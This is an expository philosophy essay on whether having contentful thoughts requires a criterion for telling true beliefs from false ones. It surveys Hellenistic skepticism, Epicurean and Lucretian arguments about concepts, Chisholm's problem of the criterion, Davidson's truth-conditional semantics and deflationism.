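# Does meaningful thought require a way to tell true beliefs from false ones?

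## The argument and what it means by a criterion

A criterion of truth is a method someone could use to tell true beliefs from false ones. Philosophers have argued about whether there is one since the Hellenistic period, which began just after Aristotle. In that period, the Stoics and the Epicureans each proposed a criterion, and skeptics attacked both. A skeptic here is anyone who holds that we have no criterion of truth or no knowledge, or who defends either view for the sake of argument.

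Most answers to the skeptic concern how good our evidence is and how much of it a belief needs. Another answer is that our thoughts would have no meaning if nothing could separate the true ones from the false ones. Since we do think, some criterion of truth must exist. The Epicureans had a version of this argument about the concepts of true and false themselves. In the twentieth century, the verification principle gave the idea new support. According to this principle, roughly, a statement about the world is meaningful only if some possible experience would count for or against it.

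In steps, the argument is this:

1. A thought has content only if its being true differs from its being false.
2. Its being true can differ from its being false only if some method could tell which it is.
3. Suppose there is no such method.
4. Then no thought has content.

The content of a thought is what a person thinks in having it, the part we report with a "that" clause, such as "that it is raining." A truth-condition is how things must be for a thought to be true, whether or not anyone can find out. Step 1 ties content to truth-conditions, and many people find it close to obvious. Yudkowsky, in *The Useful Idea of Truth*, starts from the idea that for any meaningful belief there is some way reality can be that makes it true or false. His example comes from a psychology experiment with young children. Sally hides a marble in a covered basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. Sally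 still thinks that the marble is in the basket. To credit her with that thought, we have to keep track of both where she thinks the marble is and where it actually is. Her thought is false because the two no longer match. Sally can find this out by lifting the cover. Step 2 is the claim that some such check must always be possible.

The same two premises can also be used in reverse. Thoughts have content, so their being true differs from their being false, and so some method could tell which they are. The claim that there is no content without a method is logically equivalent to the claim that if there is content, there is a method. Which form people use depends on what they are surer of. Hardly anyone wants to conclude that we have no thoughts, because concluding is itself thinking, so people use the reversed form against skeptics. Philosophers call it a transcendental argument, an argument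 that something the skeptic doubts is necessary for thought or experience.

The encyclopedia article *Criterion (Criteriology)* argues similarly that people do distinguish truth from error, and that this indicates some criterion exists. A skeptic can easily reply that people sort their beliefs into "true" and "false," but that the sorting may not match the facts. The argument that starts from content is harder to dismiss, because the skeptic needs thoughts with content in order to doubt anything.

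### A truth-condition is not yet a test

Suppose someone shakes a coin in a sealed steel box, lets it come to rest, and then melts it in a furnace before anyone has looked. The truth-condition of the thought that the coin landed heads is that it came to rest with its head side up. Anyone who knows what coins are understands this thought and knows what would make it true or false, but nobody can now find out which it is.

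A defender of step 2 can fairly answer that somebody could have opened the box in time, so there was a method even though nobody used it. This answer depends on the word "could", because the coin is a counterexample to step 2 only if a thought needs a test that someone can still carry out. Yudkowsky describes a harder case, a photon sent into the gap between galaxies. Because the universe is expanding, the photon eventually crosses a horizon beyond which nothing can return to us, and from then on no experiment will bear on whether it still exists. He thinks it plainly does. Someone who accepts the verification principle has to find a possible experience that counts for or against the photon's continued existence, or else give up the claim as meaningless.

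In the thirteenth lecture of *The Analysis of Mind* (1921), Bertrand Russell separated the question of what truth is from the question of how to tell whether a belief is true. He held that a belief is true or false through its relation to a fact, which may lie wholly outside the believer's experience. For example, the belief that today is Tuesday points toward the facts if today is Tuesday and away from them if it isn't. A person grasps the belief's meaning by knowing what would make it true and what would make it false, and needs further information to know which it is.

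Russell treated whether we can test beliefs as a separate question, and he was much less hopeful about it. He rejected self-evidence as a test because people have found falsehoods self-evident. It once seemed obvious, for example, that nobody could live at the Antipodes because they would fall off. The Austrian philosopher Alexius Meinong had proposed trusting only beliefs whose self-evidence is itself self-evident, but we can be wrong about that too, so we would need a further test of the same kind, and so on without end. Russell also rejected coherence, since a well-made novel is coherent without being true. His general objection was that any supposedly infallible criterion would itself be something we believe, possibly by mistake, and that using the criterion to justify itself would beg the question.

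Russell still accepted a more modest kind of check. You go to the station expecting a train, and the train comes. From enough checks like this, people learn which sorts of belief tend to hold up, and they have built the sciences that way. Russell conceded that none of this refutes the skeptic. At one point he also blurred his distinction between what makes a belief true and how we test it, by suggesting that the truth of an expectation may consist in the expected experience arriving. Perhaps the two do coincide for expectations about one's own next experience, but they don't for the melted coin, and Russell's general account of truth doesn't require them to.

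### What "some method" could mean

Step 2 leaves at least three things open about the method it requires:

- **Coverage.** Every thought might need a test, or only some thoughts might.
- **Quality.** The test might have to be infallible, or merely reliable, so that it gives the right answer more often than not.
- **User.** The thinker might have to be able to use it, or it might be enough that somebody else could, or that someone could in principle, such as an observer better placed than any of us will ever be.

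These choices combine into twelve readings, and the argument is not equally good on all of them.

The easiest mistake to make here is about coverage, which is whether every thought has a test or only some do. Suppose that nobody could think about coins landing heads unless people could sometimes look and see. This is plausible, since it is hard to see how a child would otherwise learn what "heads" means. It follows that some thoughts of this kind have tests, but not that each of them does, just as an election needs voters but doesn't need any particular citizen's vote. Someone who learned the concepts of heads and tails from coins on a table can use them to form the thought about the melted coin. If step 2 is to hold for every thought, it needs a reason that applies to every thought, and facts about how we learn words don't obviously supply one.

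The argument has a second gap before it reaches "a criterion of truth," because even if every thought had a test, the tests might have nothing in common. We check a coin by looking at it, a sum by adding the figures again, and what a friend meant by asking her. The claim that every thought has some test is weaker than the claim that some one test works for every thought, and only the stronger claim gives us a single procedure for telling true beliefs from false ones in general.

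The criterion's quality and user matter because the ancient dispute set the terms for later ones, and it was about a very demanding kind of criterion. In *Outlines of Pyrrhonism*, a handbook of skepticism from the late second century CE, Sextus Empiricus separated two senses of the word. The first is a standard of action, for which Sextus accepted appearances. For example, hunger leads us to food whatever the ultimate nature of food may be. The second, which he attacked, is a standard for believing that things are real or unreal. He divided the standards for belief further in a companion work. Tigani explains in *Criterion of truth and common beliefs* that sight and hearing count as criteria in the widest sense, rulers and scales in a narrower sense, and only the philosophers' own criterion in the narrowest. This last criterion applies to matters that are not evident, and its defenders considered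 it infallible and gave it authority over both the senses and measuring tools.

Tigani also offers an explanation of why anyone expected such a criterion to exist. The Greek word *kriterion* had meant a law court, where people argue both sides and the verdict is often disputed. The philosophers instead modeled their criterion on the builder's straight edge, which settles beyond argument whether a wall is straight. In her view, this comparison made it seem like common sense that we have an equally decisive instrument inside us. If she is right, an opponent who finds it absurd to doubt that we have a criterion may be relying on a metaphor.

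Step 2 of the argument from meaning is most believable when "method" means something undemanding, but the skeptic usually denies that we have a method in a more demanding sense. If content requires only that some thoughts have a fairly reliable test that somebody could use, then step 4 would not follow, because a skeptic who denies that each of us has an infallible test for all our beliefs has not denied that such tests exist. Anyone defending the argument has to say what "method" means and use it in the same sense in steps 2 and 3.

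### Why a skeptic denies that we have one

The skeptic's reason for step 3 is a circle, which ancient writers called the *diallelus*, or wheel. Chisholm paraphrases it from Montaigne in *The Problem of the Criterion* (1982). To know whether things are as they seem, we need a procedure for telling true appearances from false ones. But we can't know whether the procedure separates them correctly unless we already know which appearances are true.

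Chisholm borrows a comparison from Descartes. Someone with a pile of apples wants to throw out the bad ones before they spoil the rest. That is easy, because good and bad apples look, feel and taste different, and we already know the signs. With beliefs, we are still trying to find the signs that distinguish true ones from false ones. If we test our method for sorting beliefs by a second method, we need a third to test the second, and so on. If we assume that our method works, then, as Sextus Empiricus pointed out, someone who assumes the opposite has as much right to be believed.

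We can ask what we know and how we decide whether we know it. Chisholm sorts the possible responses by which question they answer first.

A *methodist* starts with a criterion and uses it to work out what we know. Chisholm's example is the empiricism of Locke and Hume, on which a belief is good only if it bears the right relation to sense experience. He objects that starting with such a broad principle is arbitrary, and that Hume's version rejects good beliefs along with bad ones, leaving us with knowledge of little beyond our sensations.

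A *particularist* starts with particular things we know, such as that this is a hand, and works from them toward criteria. Thomas Reid and G. E. Moore argued this way, and so does Chisholm. In his view, I need no test to know that this is a hand. We examine what we already know and formulate rules that fit it. One such rule is to trust the senses unless the particular occasion gives us reason for suspicion.

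*Skepticism* is the position that neither question has an answer until the other does, so that neither has an answer at all.

Chisholm doesn't claim to have refuted the other two. "We can deal with the problem only by begging the question," he writes, and all he adds in favor of particularism is that we do know many things, which restates the position more than it defends it. But the skeptic is in no better position. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of the Criterion*, the skeptical response assumes both that neither question has an independent answer and that questions without independent answers can't be answered at all. Some coherentists accept the first assumption but reject the second. They start with beliefs and criteria together and adjust each to fit the other, although this also assumes something the skeptic disputes.

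The argument from meaning would appeal to someone stuck on this wheel because it is meant to establish a criterion, or at least that one exists, from a premise the skeptic has to use. But the wheel is a problem about telling which beliefs are true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explicitly distinguishes this from the problem of what truth is, and says that a person could have a complete theory of truth and still have no idea how to start sorting beliefs. A skeptic can therefore grant that every belief has a truth-condition, deny that we can tell which truth-conditions obtain, and reject step 2.

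Sextus would not have asserted step 3. He thought it dogmatic to declare that there is no criterion, and he suspended judgment because the arguments on each side seemed equally strong. His opponents thought that even suspending judgment went too far. The Stoics and their allies had long argued that without a criterion a person can't even believe that it is day, and so can't act. Jonathan Barnes, a modern scholar of ancient philosophy, argued similarly that ordinary belief presupposes the doctrine that there is a criterion, because to affirm that the bathwater is tepid I need a way of judging that my feeling matches the water. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sextus Empiricus* replies that doubting whether one has a criterion is different from lacking one. If the Epicureans were right that perception is a criterion, then anyone with working eyes has it, even if they doubt that they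 do, and could lose it only by losing their sight. The same distinction limits what the argument from meaning could achieve, since a person might have a criterion and never be in a position to say that she does.

Deflationists dispute step 1 because they hold that "it is true that p" means no more than p, so truth cannot explain meaning. Semantic externalists can accept that content needs truth-conditions, but they dispute step 2. They hold that what our words and thoughts are about depends partly on our surroundings and our community.

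## Whether the concepts of true and false must come from known truths

The oldest version of the argument from meaning is about where our concepts come from. Someone who says that nobody has ever found out a truth still seems to understand the words "true" and "false" when using them, and the Epicureans asked how such a person could have learned what they mean. They thought that people get the concept of truth from truths they have found out, so anyone who has the concept has already found out some truths.

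### Epicurus on sensations and preconceptions

Epicurus recognized three criteria of truth: sensations, feelings such as pleasure and pain, and what he called preconceptions. He defended the senses in the twenty-third of his *Principal Doctrines*, a list of short philosophical statements. If you reject all your sensations, he wrote, you will have no standard for judging even the ones you call false. Someone who says that an oar in the water only looks bent is relying on other evidence, such as how the oar feels or how it looks on land. He can't use that evidence if he has rejected touch and sight altogether.

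The twenty-fourth doctrine, which Long and Sedley translate in *The Hellenistic philosophers*, extends this to rejecting even one sensation outright. Epicurus wanted people to separate what they are sensing now from the opinions they add to it, which still need evidence. If you blame a sensation for a mistaken opinion, you lose your reason for trusting other sensations. You also can no longer rule out falsehood if you treat every opinion as settled before you have the evidence.

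Both doctrines are about judging. A person who calls something false needs a standard to judge it by, but it doesn't follow that she needs one to understand the word "false". A skeptic who suspends judgment doesn't call any sensation false, so these doctrines do little to refute him.

Epicurus came closer to the question of meaning in his *Letter to Herodotus*. He advised Herodotus to grasp what underlies words before starting any inquiry, because otherwise we will either go on proving things forever or use empty words. He held that the primary concept that goes with each word must be clear without further proof. Scholars generally take these primary concepts to be preconceptions (*prolepseis* in Greek), general notions that repeated experience has left in memory. When someone says "man", the outline of a man comes to mind because we have seen many men. The ancient biographer Diogenes Laertius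 explains that nobody could ask whether the animal over there is a horse or a cow without having already learned what horses and cows look like.

Long and Sedley suggest that Epicurus was answering a puzzle from Plato's *Meno* about how you can look for something if you don't already know what it is. Plato answered that the soul knew it before birth, but Epicurus thought that ordinary perception earlier in life was enough. Long and Sedley list truth among the things he thought we have preconceptions of, along with body, man and usefulness.

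According to *Epicureans on Preconceptions and Other Concepts*, the Epicureans held that preconceptions could serve as criteria because they are necessarily accurate. But philosophers disagreed about which notions were preconceptions. The Stoics said that everyone preconceives the gods as looking after the world. The Epicureans replied that people had reached this idea by bad reasoning, and that it conflicted with a more basic notion of the gods as blessed. If a notion can be mistaken for a preconception, we need a way to tell which notions are preconceptions, and this leads back to the circle in the problem of the criterion.

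### Lucretius's two arguments against the skeptic

Lucretius set out the Epicurean case in about fifty lines of the fourth book of *De Rerum Natura*, a Latin poem of the first century BCE. Long and Sedley think Epicurus was arguing against followers of Democritus, such as Metrodorus of Chios, who had turned Democritus's doubts about the senses into a general skepticism.

Lucretius begins by charging the skeptic with refuting himself. Someone who thinks that nothing is known doesn't know whether even this can be known, since he admits to knowing nothing. Lucretius declines to argue with such a man, who he says has put his head where his feet should be. In Long and Sedley's reading, his point is that nobody could consistently commit himself to the claim that nothing is known. The claim doesn't contradict itself, since it could be true in a world without any thinkers, for example. A skeptic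 can avoid the charge by suspending judgment, as Sextus did.

Lucretius then grants, for the sake of argument, that the skeptic knows this one thing. He asks how a man who has never seen anything true in the world knows what knowing and not knowing are. He also asks where the man got his concepts of true and false, and what showed him that the doubtful differs from the certain. These questions apply even to a skeptic whose position is consistent, since he too must have got his concepts from somewhere.

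There are two ways to understand this. Long and Sedley emphasize that the skeptic can't state his view without distinguishing knowing from not knowing, and that "true" and "certain" belong in any definition of knowing. He therefore relies on distinctions that he can't admit to knowing. A skeptic could reply that he uses these words as other people do and makes no claim to know anything about them. Diego Zucca emphasizes learning instead, in a chapter of *Lucretius Poet and Philosopher* (2020), which he edited with Hardie and Prosperi. To form a preconception of something, you need to have come across many genuine instances of it. Otherwise the preconception would have no content, and you couldn't even recognize that the thing is never to be found. Zucca's version is harder to answer, and it has a simple form:

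1. The skeptic has the concept of truth, since he uses it to state his view.
2. Nobody can have the concept of truth without having met genuine truths.
3. So the skeptic has met genuine truths.

Lucretius argues for the stronger conclusion that whatever the senses perceive at any time is true. He says that the concept of truth comes from the senses and that nothing can refute them, because whatever refuted them would have to be more trustworthy. Reason can't do it, since reason depends on the senses and is false if they are. One sense can't refute another, because the eyes perceive colors and the tongue perceives flavors. Nor can a sense refute itself, because all its perceptions deserve equal trust. A square tower looks round from far away, but Lucretius would rather give a wrong explanation of this than stop trusting the senses, since without that trust people would walk off cliffs. He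 compares a philosophy that starts from false senses to a house whose builder used a crooked ruler.

The skeptics had also noticed that conflicting impressions seem equally trustworthy, and they concluded that we should accept neither. Long and Sedley explain that Epicurus could conclude that we should accept both only because he thought he had already ruled out the view that all sensations are false. The argument about concepts was part of his case against that view, so his conclusion depends partly on it.

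We can accept both impressions of the tower only if "true" means something different for sensations than for beliefs. Epicurus thought that sensation involves no interpretation, and Long and Sedley compare it to photography. A small, blurred photograph of Socrates in the distance is an accurate record of the light that reached the camera. When Orestes went mad and saw the Furies, images really reached him, and his mistake was to judge that they came from solid bodies. Other scholars have taken "all perceptions are true" to mean only that perceptions are real events, or that things look to us the way they look. Zucca objects that a skeptic could agree with either claim. He thinks Epicureans called perceptions true in the sense that a ruler is true, meaning that they lead to correct judgments when people use them properly.

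This makes it less clear how sensation could teach anyone the concept of a true belief, because sensations aren't beliefs. It also leaves the concept of falsehood without a source, since no sensation is ever false. An Epicurean could answer with one of the school's own examples. You see someone far away and think it's Plato. When he comes closer, you see whether it is. These episodes involve a belief as well as a sensation, and a child goes through thousands of them, sometimes finding the belief right and sometimes wrong. They are a more plausible source for the two concepts than sensation alone. But a skeptic will say that the child has learned only what it's like for a belief to *seem* confirmed.

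### Whether skeptics can inquire into what they do not grasp

The Epicureans and Stoics used similar reasoning about concepts in general. According to Ierodiakonou's *The Stoics on Conceptions and Concepts*, the Stoics considered concepts fundamental to acquiring knowledge. The skeptics presented themselves as still looking for answers, and the word "skeptic" comes from a Greek verb for investigating (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Their opponents replied that skeptics couldn't investigate anything.

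Sextus reports this objection at the beginning of the second book of *Outlines of Pyrrhonism*. The objection is that if the skeptics apprehend what the dogmatists (his name for philosophers with doctrines) say, they have nothing left to be puzzled about, and if they don't, they can't discuss it. In *Against the Logicians*, he reports that the Epicureans made a similar argument about proof. If you have a notion of what proof is, they argued, then proof exists, and if you don't, you can't investigate it.

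Sextus answered by separating two meanings of "apprehend". For the Stoics, to apprehend something was to assent to an impression that comes from what is real, matches it exactly, and could not have come from anything unreal. In a weaker sense, to apprehend something is to think of it without affirming that it is real, as the dogmatists agreed we can do with unreal things such as centaurs. Sextus argued that inquiry can require only the weaker kind. If it required the stronger kind, a Stoic who wanted to argue against the Epicurean view that pleasure is good would first have to grasp that this view is true, and so could no longer be a Stoic. Dogmatists would also be unable to discover anything that isn't evident, because they would have to apprehend it before investigating it and investigate it before apprehending it. Sextus added that skeptics continue to investigate, while dogmatists have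 stopped because they think they have found the truth.

He gave the Epicureans two answers. One was that he had many conflicting notions of proof and couldn't decide between them. The other was that having a notion of something doesn't make it exist. Epicurus, for example, denied that there are four elements, and he must have had the concept of them to do so.

Scholars disagree about how much Sextus meant to claim. Grgić (2008), in *Sextus Empiricus and the Possibility of Inquiry*, argues that Sextus was shifting the burden of proof to the dogmatists, who have to show that they can inquire themselves before they complain that skeptics can't. Grgić thinks even the idea of inquiring on the basis of appearances is a move in the debate. If Grgić is right, Sextus never proposed a theory of concepts and showed only that his opponents hadn't justified their objection.

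In *A New Answer to an Old Puzzle*, Tigani reports that Gail Fine also takes Sextus to be arguing that dogmatists can't inquire, and that Fine considers his point about Stoics investigating Epicurean views a poor one. Tigani thinks Sextus instead wanted to make the dogmatists accept that simply thinking of something is the only starting point for inquiry into what isn't evident. She points out that Fine skips most of the passage about non-evident things, which Sextus considered his decisive argument.

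Richard Bett, in *Doing Things with Concepts in Sextus Empiricus*, thinks that the two answers to the Epicureans are inconsistent, because the first concedes that having a concept brings a belief with it and the second denies this. (Tigani thinks that the second depends on the first, since the disagreement among our notions shows that they aren't knowledge.) Bett finds a better and more positive answer in the *Outlines*, where Sextus says that concepts come to the skeptic passively. They form in his mind as he grows up or reads the Stoics, and he doesn't have to endorse them.

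A skeptic might still have to hold some beliefs in order to have concepts. People probably wouldn't have come up with the concept of a criterion of truth unless they had believed they had one. Bett replies that later users of a concept don't have to share the belief that gave rise to it, just as we can have the concept of a witch without believing in witches. He finds it harder to deal with beliefs that seem to be part of the concept. If your concept of nobility includes standing up to tyrants, then you seem to believe that standing up to tyrants is noble. Bett answers that certain ideas occur to the skeptic together, as smoke makes us think of fire, and that the skeptic remains free to revise the connection.

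Tigani allows the skeptic beliefs about what the dogmatists mean. He can believe that he has understood Aristotle's definition of place without believing that the definition is correct. She limits this account to philosophical debate, because it would be absurd for a skeptic to find his food delicious without thinking that there was food in his mouth.

Tigani's answer works well for "place", which the skeptic can treat as someone else's technical term. It works less well for "true", because the skeptic uses that word himself when he says he hasn't found out which view is true. Bett's answer also covers the skeptic's own words. The skeptic can use "true" in whatever way comes naturally, and find himself unable to accept both a statement and its denial. This explains how he can use the concept without dogmatism, but not how he acquired it, which is what Lucretius had asked.

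Our ability to think of centaurs doesn't settle that question either. Sextus often used the Stoic and Epicurean theory that we form concepts either from direct experience or by altering what we have experienced. We get the centaur by combining a man and a horse, and the Cyclops by enlarging a man. In *Against the Logicians*, he even used the theory to argue that philosophers who completely distrust the senses leave us no way to form any concepts. As Bett says, Sextus borrowed the theory from his opponents and didn't insist on it. But the theory allows Lucretius to say that even our concepts of unreal things come from real parts. If we formed the concept of truth in the same way, it isn't obvious what its parts would be.

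### Getting the concepts without a known truth

Lucretius's argument therefore depends on its second step, that nobody can have the concept of truth without having encountered truths. Someone might have acquired the concept in at least three other ways.

Someone might get the concept of falsehood from conflicting appearances. If a tower looks round from a distance and square from nearby, and she realizes that it can't be both, she can conclude that at least one appearance is misleading, even if she never learns which. She would then have a use for the word "false" without having identified a single truth. Even the Epicureans, who denied that the two sensations conflict because they thought each had a different object, would have to admit that the opinions "the tower is round" and "the tower is square" conflict. A stronger objection is that she can't recognize the conflict unless she already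 understands that the two opinions can't both be true. But perhaps she could begin without that understanding. She might expect a round tower, find a square one, and only gradually form the idea of a mistake. It's hard to say when in this process she would have the concept.

Conflicts also show how little it can take to have "met a truth." Either the tower is square or it isn't, so anyone who has considered both possibilities has had a true thought in mind. The skeptic can agree that some of his thoughts are true in this way. To challenge him, Lucretius must assume that the learner has *recognized* a truth, and this stronger premise is much easier to doubt.

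She might also have got the concept from beliefs that only seemed true. People learned the word "witch" by hearing it applied to women who weren't witches. Nobody has seen a perfectly straight edge, but anyone who has used a ruler has a good idea of what one would be. Sextus, however, argued that nobody can conceive of a line in geometry, with length and no breadth, because if we imagine a strip getting narrower until its breadth is gone, its length goes too. Most people who have studied geometry would say they can conceive of such a line. If they are right, our concepts can go beyond the examples from which we learned them.

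A defender of Lucretius could reply that "true" is harder to build from other concepts than "witch" is. If every belief a person had ever called true was false, why think that her word "true" means *true*, and not just *seems confirmed*? This is a serious question, but it's about what gives her word its meaning now, and how she learned it may be only part of the answer. Michael Dummett raised a related question in the twentieth century about how anyone could learn what it is for a sentence to be true when nobody can check it.

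Finally, the concept of truth might be innate. If people are born with it, or with a disposition to develop it, they don't need to know any truths first. Plato's version wouldn't help the skeptic, because Plato thought that the soul had been acquainted with reality before birth. But someone could hold that we have the concept by nature, without any such acquaintance. Lucretius might respond that creatures with mostly false beliefs about dangers such as cliffs wouldn't have lived long enough to pass anything on. That may well be right, but it relies on knowledge of animals and cliffs, which the skeptic hasn't granted that we have.

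The Epicureans would have to rule out all of these possibilities using their general theory of how concepts form. That theory rests on observations of how people learn, so it assumes that the senses are reliable. Long and Sedley point out that Epicurus couldn't use his physical account of perception to prove that sensations are true, because the account already assumes that perception is accurate. The same restriction should apply to his theory of concepts.

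### From having met truths to having a test

If Lucretius is right that everyone who has the concept of truth got it by recognizing truths, then anyone who claims that nobody has ever recognized one is mistaken. This would refute Metrodorus, at least if he meant his skepticism without exceptions. It would be a weaker objection to Sextus, who made no such claim.

Learning the concept of truth from known truths wouldn't give anyone a way to tell which of her present beliefs are true. Most of us can't remember the dogs from which we learned the word "dog". Similarly, a person might have learned the word "true" from a few episodes in childhood and since forgotten them. Even if she remembered them, she might not be able to use the same methods to find out what she wants to know now, such as whether the gods care about the world.

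Lucretius tried to reach a general criterion by adding that nothing has more authority than the senses. If that's true, we have nothing better to correct them with, but they could still be wrong, just as a builder's only ruler could be crooked even if he has no way to show it.

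## Whether content needs truth-conditions, and the deflationist answer

The argument from meaning starts from the premise that a thought has content only if its being true differs from its being false. Aristotle gave an early defense of something like this premise in his reply to people who held that a statement and its denial can both be true.

### What a thought rules out

Aristotle wrote in the *Metaphysics* that the most certain of all principles is that the same attribute can't both belong and not belong to the same thing at the same time and in the same respect. He thought nobody could prove this, because every proof has to start somewhere and nothing is more certain to start from. But he thought he could refute anyone who denied it, provided the person would say something. The opponent only has to use a word that means something to himself and to someone else, and if he won't, Aristotle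 wrote, he is no better than a vegetable. Aristotle doesn't require him to assert that anything is the case, since that might beg the question.

Suppose the opponent says "man" and means "two-footed animal" by it. Then whatever is a man has to be a two-footed animal, and can't at the same time fail to be one. If the opponent replies that the thing is both a man and not a man, he has given up the meaning he started with. Aristotle concluded that someone who always answers "yes and no" says nothing. He also doubted that anyone really thinks this way. People who believe they should walk to Megara set out instead of staying at home, and they avoid wells on the way, so they evidently don't think falling in is both good and not good.

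This supports the first premise well, because a claim compatible with its own denial gives a listener no information. It doesn't support the second, because Aristotle's opponent has to exclude something but doesn't need a way to find out whether what he excludes is the case.

We can measure exactly how much a belief excludes. If a belief is true in k of n equally likely cases, it carries log2(n/k) bits of information, so a belief that rules out half the cases carries one bit. Tossing three coins has eight equally likely outcomes. The belief that the first two coins landed heads is true in two of them, so it carries log2(8/2) = 2 bits. The belief that at least one coin landed heads rules out only one outcome and carries about 0.19 bits. The belief that each coin landed either heads or tails is true in all eight outcomes and carries no information.

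The number of bits measures how much a belief rules out, but not which cases it rules out. The belief that the last two coins landed tails also carries 2 bits, but it's a different belief. To capture a belief's content, we need to know which cases it leaves open. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deflationism About Truth* (1997), a prominent approach in linguistics, following David Lewis and Robert Stalnaker, treats what a sentence expresses as the set of possible worlds in which it is true.

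None of this requires a test. The thought that the coin in the furnace landed heads rules out one of two equally likely cases, so it carries one bit of information, even though nobody can now find out how the coin landed.

### Davidson on truth and meaning

Donald Davidson gave a different reason for connecting content with truth-conditions. People who have learned only a finite number of words can understand any number of sentences they have never heard before. Davidson inferred that the meaning of a sentence must depend systematically on the meanings of its parts. He wanted a theory that would show how, and he thought the logician Alfred Tarski had already built most of it for another purpose.

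Tarski had shown how to define "true" for a formal language. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* illustrates the method with German. One axiom tells us that "Schnee" means snow. Another tells us that "ist weiss" applies to a thing if and only if the thing is white. With a rule for putting the two together, we can derive this:

"Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white.

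A complete theory would yield one such statement, a *T-sentence*, for every sentence of the language. Tarski required the right-hand side of each to translate the sentence on the left, so he took meaning for granted and used it to explain truth. Davidson wanted to explain meaning in terms of truth. He therefore couldn't assume which sentences translate which, and required only that the T-sentences be true.

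Requiring only that T-sentences be true seems too weak. Snow is white and grass is green, so it is also true that "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if grass is green, but nobody would say that this gives the meaning of the German sentence. Davidson had two main replies. First, a theory that connects "Schnee" with grass will go wrong elsewhere, for example when Germans point at snow and say "Das ist Schnee". Second, T-sentences are supposed to be laws, which tell us what would be the case in other circumstances. If snow were some other color and grass were still green, "Schnee ist weiss" would be false, and only the theory that connects "Schnee" with snow predicts this. Critics answered that Davidson had brought in more than the truth of T-sentences. He agreed that an interpreter needs to know more than this, but denied that it damaged his project.

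If Davidson was right, anyone who understands a language knows something that a theory of truth-conditions describes. On his account, an interpreter finds out what "Schnee" means by watching what Germans say when there is snow around. She uses these observations to test her theory of the language, but the theory also gives the truth-conditions of German sentences that neither she nor any German can check, such as sentences about snow that fell before there were people.

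### Meaning without describing anything

Necessary truths are a problem for the idea that content consists in ruling out possibilities. It is true in every possible case that 7 is prime and that there is no largest prime. Neither belief rules anything out, so both carry zero bits. If their content were just the set of cases in which they are true, they would have the same content. But many children know that 7 is prime without having wondered whether there is a largest prime.

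One response is that people who learn mathematics are learning which sentences express the necessary truth. Another divides contents more finely, for example by identifying a proposition with the possible states of affairs that would *make* it true, so that two propositions can differ even if they are true in exactly the same cases. The first premise can survive on either response, but only in a vaguer form. We understand the supposition that there is a largest prime well enough to derive a contradiction from it, so we have some understanding of the difference between the theorem's being true and its being false. That difference can't be between two sets of possible cases, because one of the sets is empty.

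Questions and commands have meaning but are neither true nor false. If content is what a "that" clause reports, they are not counterexamples to the claim that content needs truth-conditions, because we ask *whether* it is raining and tell someone *to* shut the door. They also fit fairly well with the idea that content divides possibilities. A command divides them into those in which the listener obeys and those in which he doesn't, and someone who asks a question wants to know which of several possibilities is actual.

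Moral claims are harder, since people do say and believe *that* lying is wrong. Expressivists hold that someone who says this is expressing an attitude, such as disapproval of lying, and isn't describing anything. Some have concluded that moral claims are neither true nor false. They then have to explain why "Lying is wrong" and "Lying isn't wrong" exclude each other, perhaps by saying that one can't sensibly disapprove of a thing and tolerate it at once. If this explanation works, claims can exclude each other, and so have content of a kind, without having truth-conditions. But an expressivist may not need to give up truth. If "It's true that lying is wrong" means no more than "Lying is wrong", anyone willing to say the second can also say the first.

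### The deflationist account of truth

That last idea is deflationism. Deflationists start from this schema:

The proposition that p is true if and only if p.

In the schema "the proposition that p is true if and only if p", we can replace "p" with any declarative sentence. For example, the proposition that it rained in Oslo yesterday is true if and only if it rained in Oslo yesterday. Nearly everyone accepts such statements. Deflationists add that there is nothing else significant to say about truth, so we don't need to ask whether it consists in correspondence to the facts or in coherence among our beliefs.

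Gottlob Frege observed that "It is true that I smell the scent of violets" has the same content as "I smell the scent of violets". Frank Ramsey made the same point in the 1920s, using the murder of Caesar as his example, and noticed that the reference to truth is harder to remove from some sentences. If I say "He is always right", I can't just delete it, because I haven't said what he asserts. Ramsey's solution was "For all p, if he asserts p, then p". Later deflationists think that sentences like "He is always right" are the reason we have the word "true". Suppose Jones trusts Smith completely. Jones believes that if Smith says that birds are dinosaurs, then birds are dinosaurs, and that if Smith says that time flies, then time flies, and so on without end. "Everything Smith says is true" lets him express the whole list at once.

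Deflationists disagree about whether the schema applies to sentences or to the propositions that sentences express. If English speakers had used "white" for the color of coal, the sentence "Snow is white" could have been false even with snow exactly as white as it is. Hartry Field, who prefers sentences, therefore has to apply the schema to sentences that already have their meanings. Paul Horwich applies it to propositions, so his version also takes meaning as given before it explains truth.

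Deflationists also hold that true propositions have no underlying nature in common. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the examples that Caracas is the capital of Venezuela and that the earth revolves around the sun. The political history of Venezuela explains the first, the physics of the solar system explains the second, and there is no further explanation of why both are true. On this view, being true is more like being a game than being a mammal, because mammals share an ancestry and games may have nothing comparable in common. If that is correct, there is little reason to expect a single criterion for picking out truths in general, since it would have no common feature to rely on.

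Critics reply that truth does have a nature, because it explains things. Suppose Mary wants to go to a party and believes that it is at 1001 Northside Avenue. If her belief is true, she will probably get there. A deflationist can explain her success without mentioning truth: she believes the party is at that address, and the party is there. The general claim that people with true beliefs tend to get what they want then sums up an endless list of such explanations. Philip Kitcher objected that this does not account for systematic success. A person with a good map succeeds over and over, on routes she has never tried before, and it seems natural to explain all of these successes by the accuracy of the map. Chase Wrenn agreed that deflationists owe an explanation of systematic success, but argued that they are in a better position to give one than their opponents.

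### One equation and two unknowns

Michael Dummett argued in 1959 that nobody can both explain "true" by the schema and explain meaning by truth-conditions. Suppose I tell you that "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white. If you know what truth is but not what the German sentence means, you learn something about the sentence. If you know what the sentence means but not what truth is, you might learn something about the word "true". But if you know neither, you can't work out either one, which Horwich compares to having "a single equation and two unknowns".

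The same difficulty comes up for thoughts. On Ramsey's definition, a belief is true if it is a belief that p, for some p, and p. To apply this, we need to know what makes a belief the belief that p. If the answer has to mention truth, the definition is circular, as the 3:16 AM essay *Strawson on Truth and Belief* points out.

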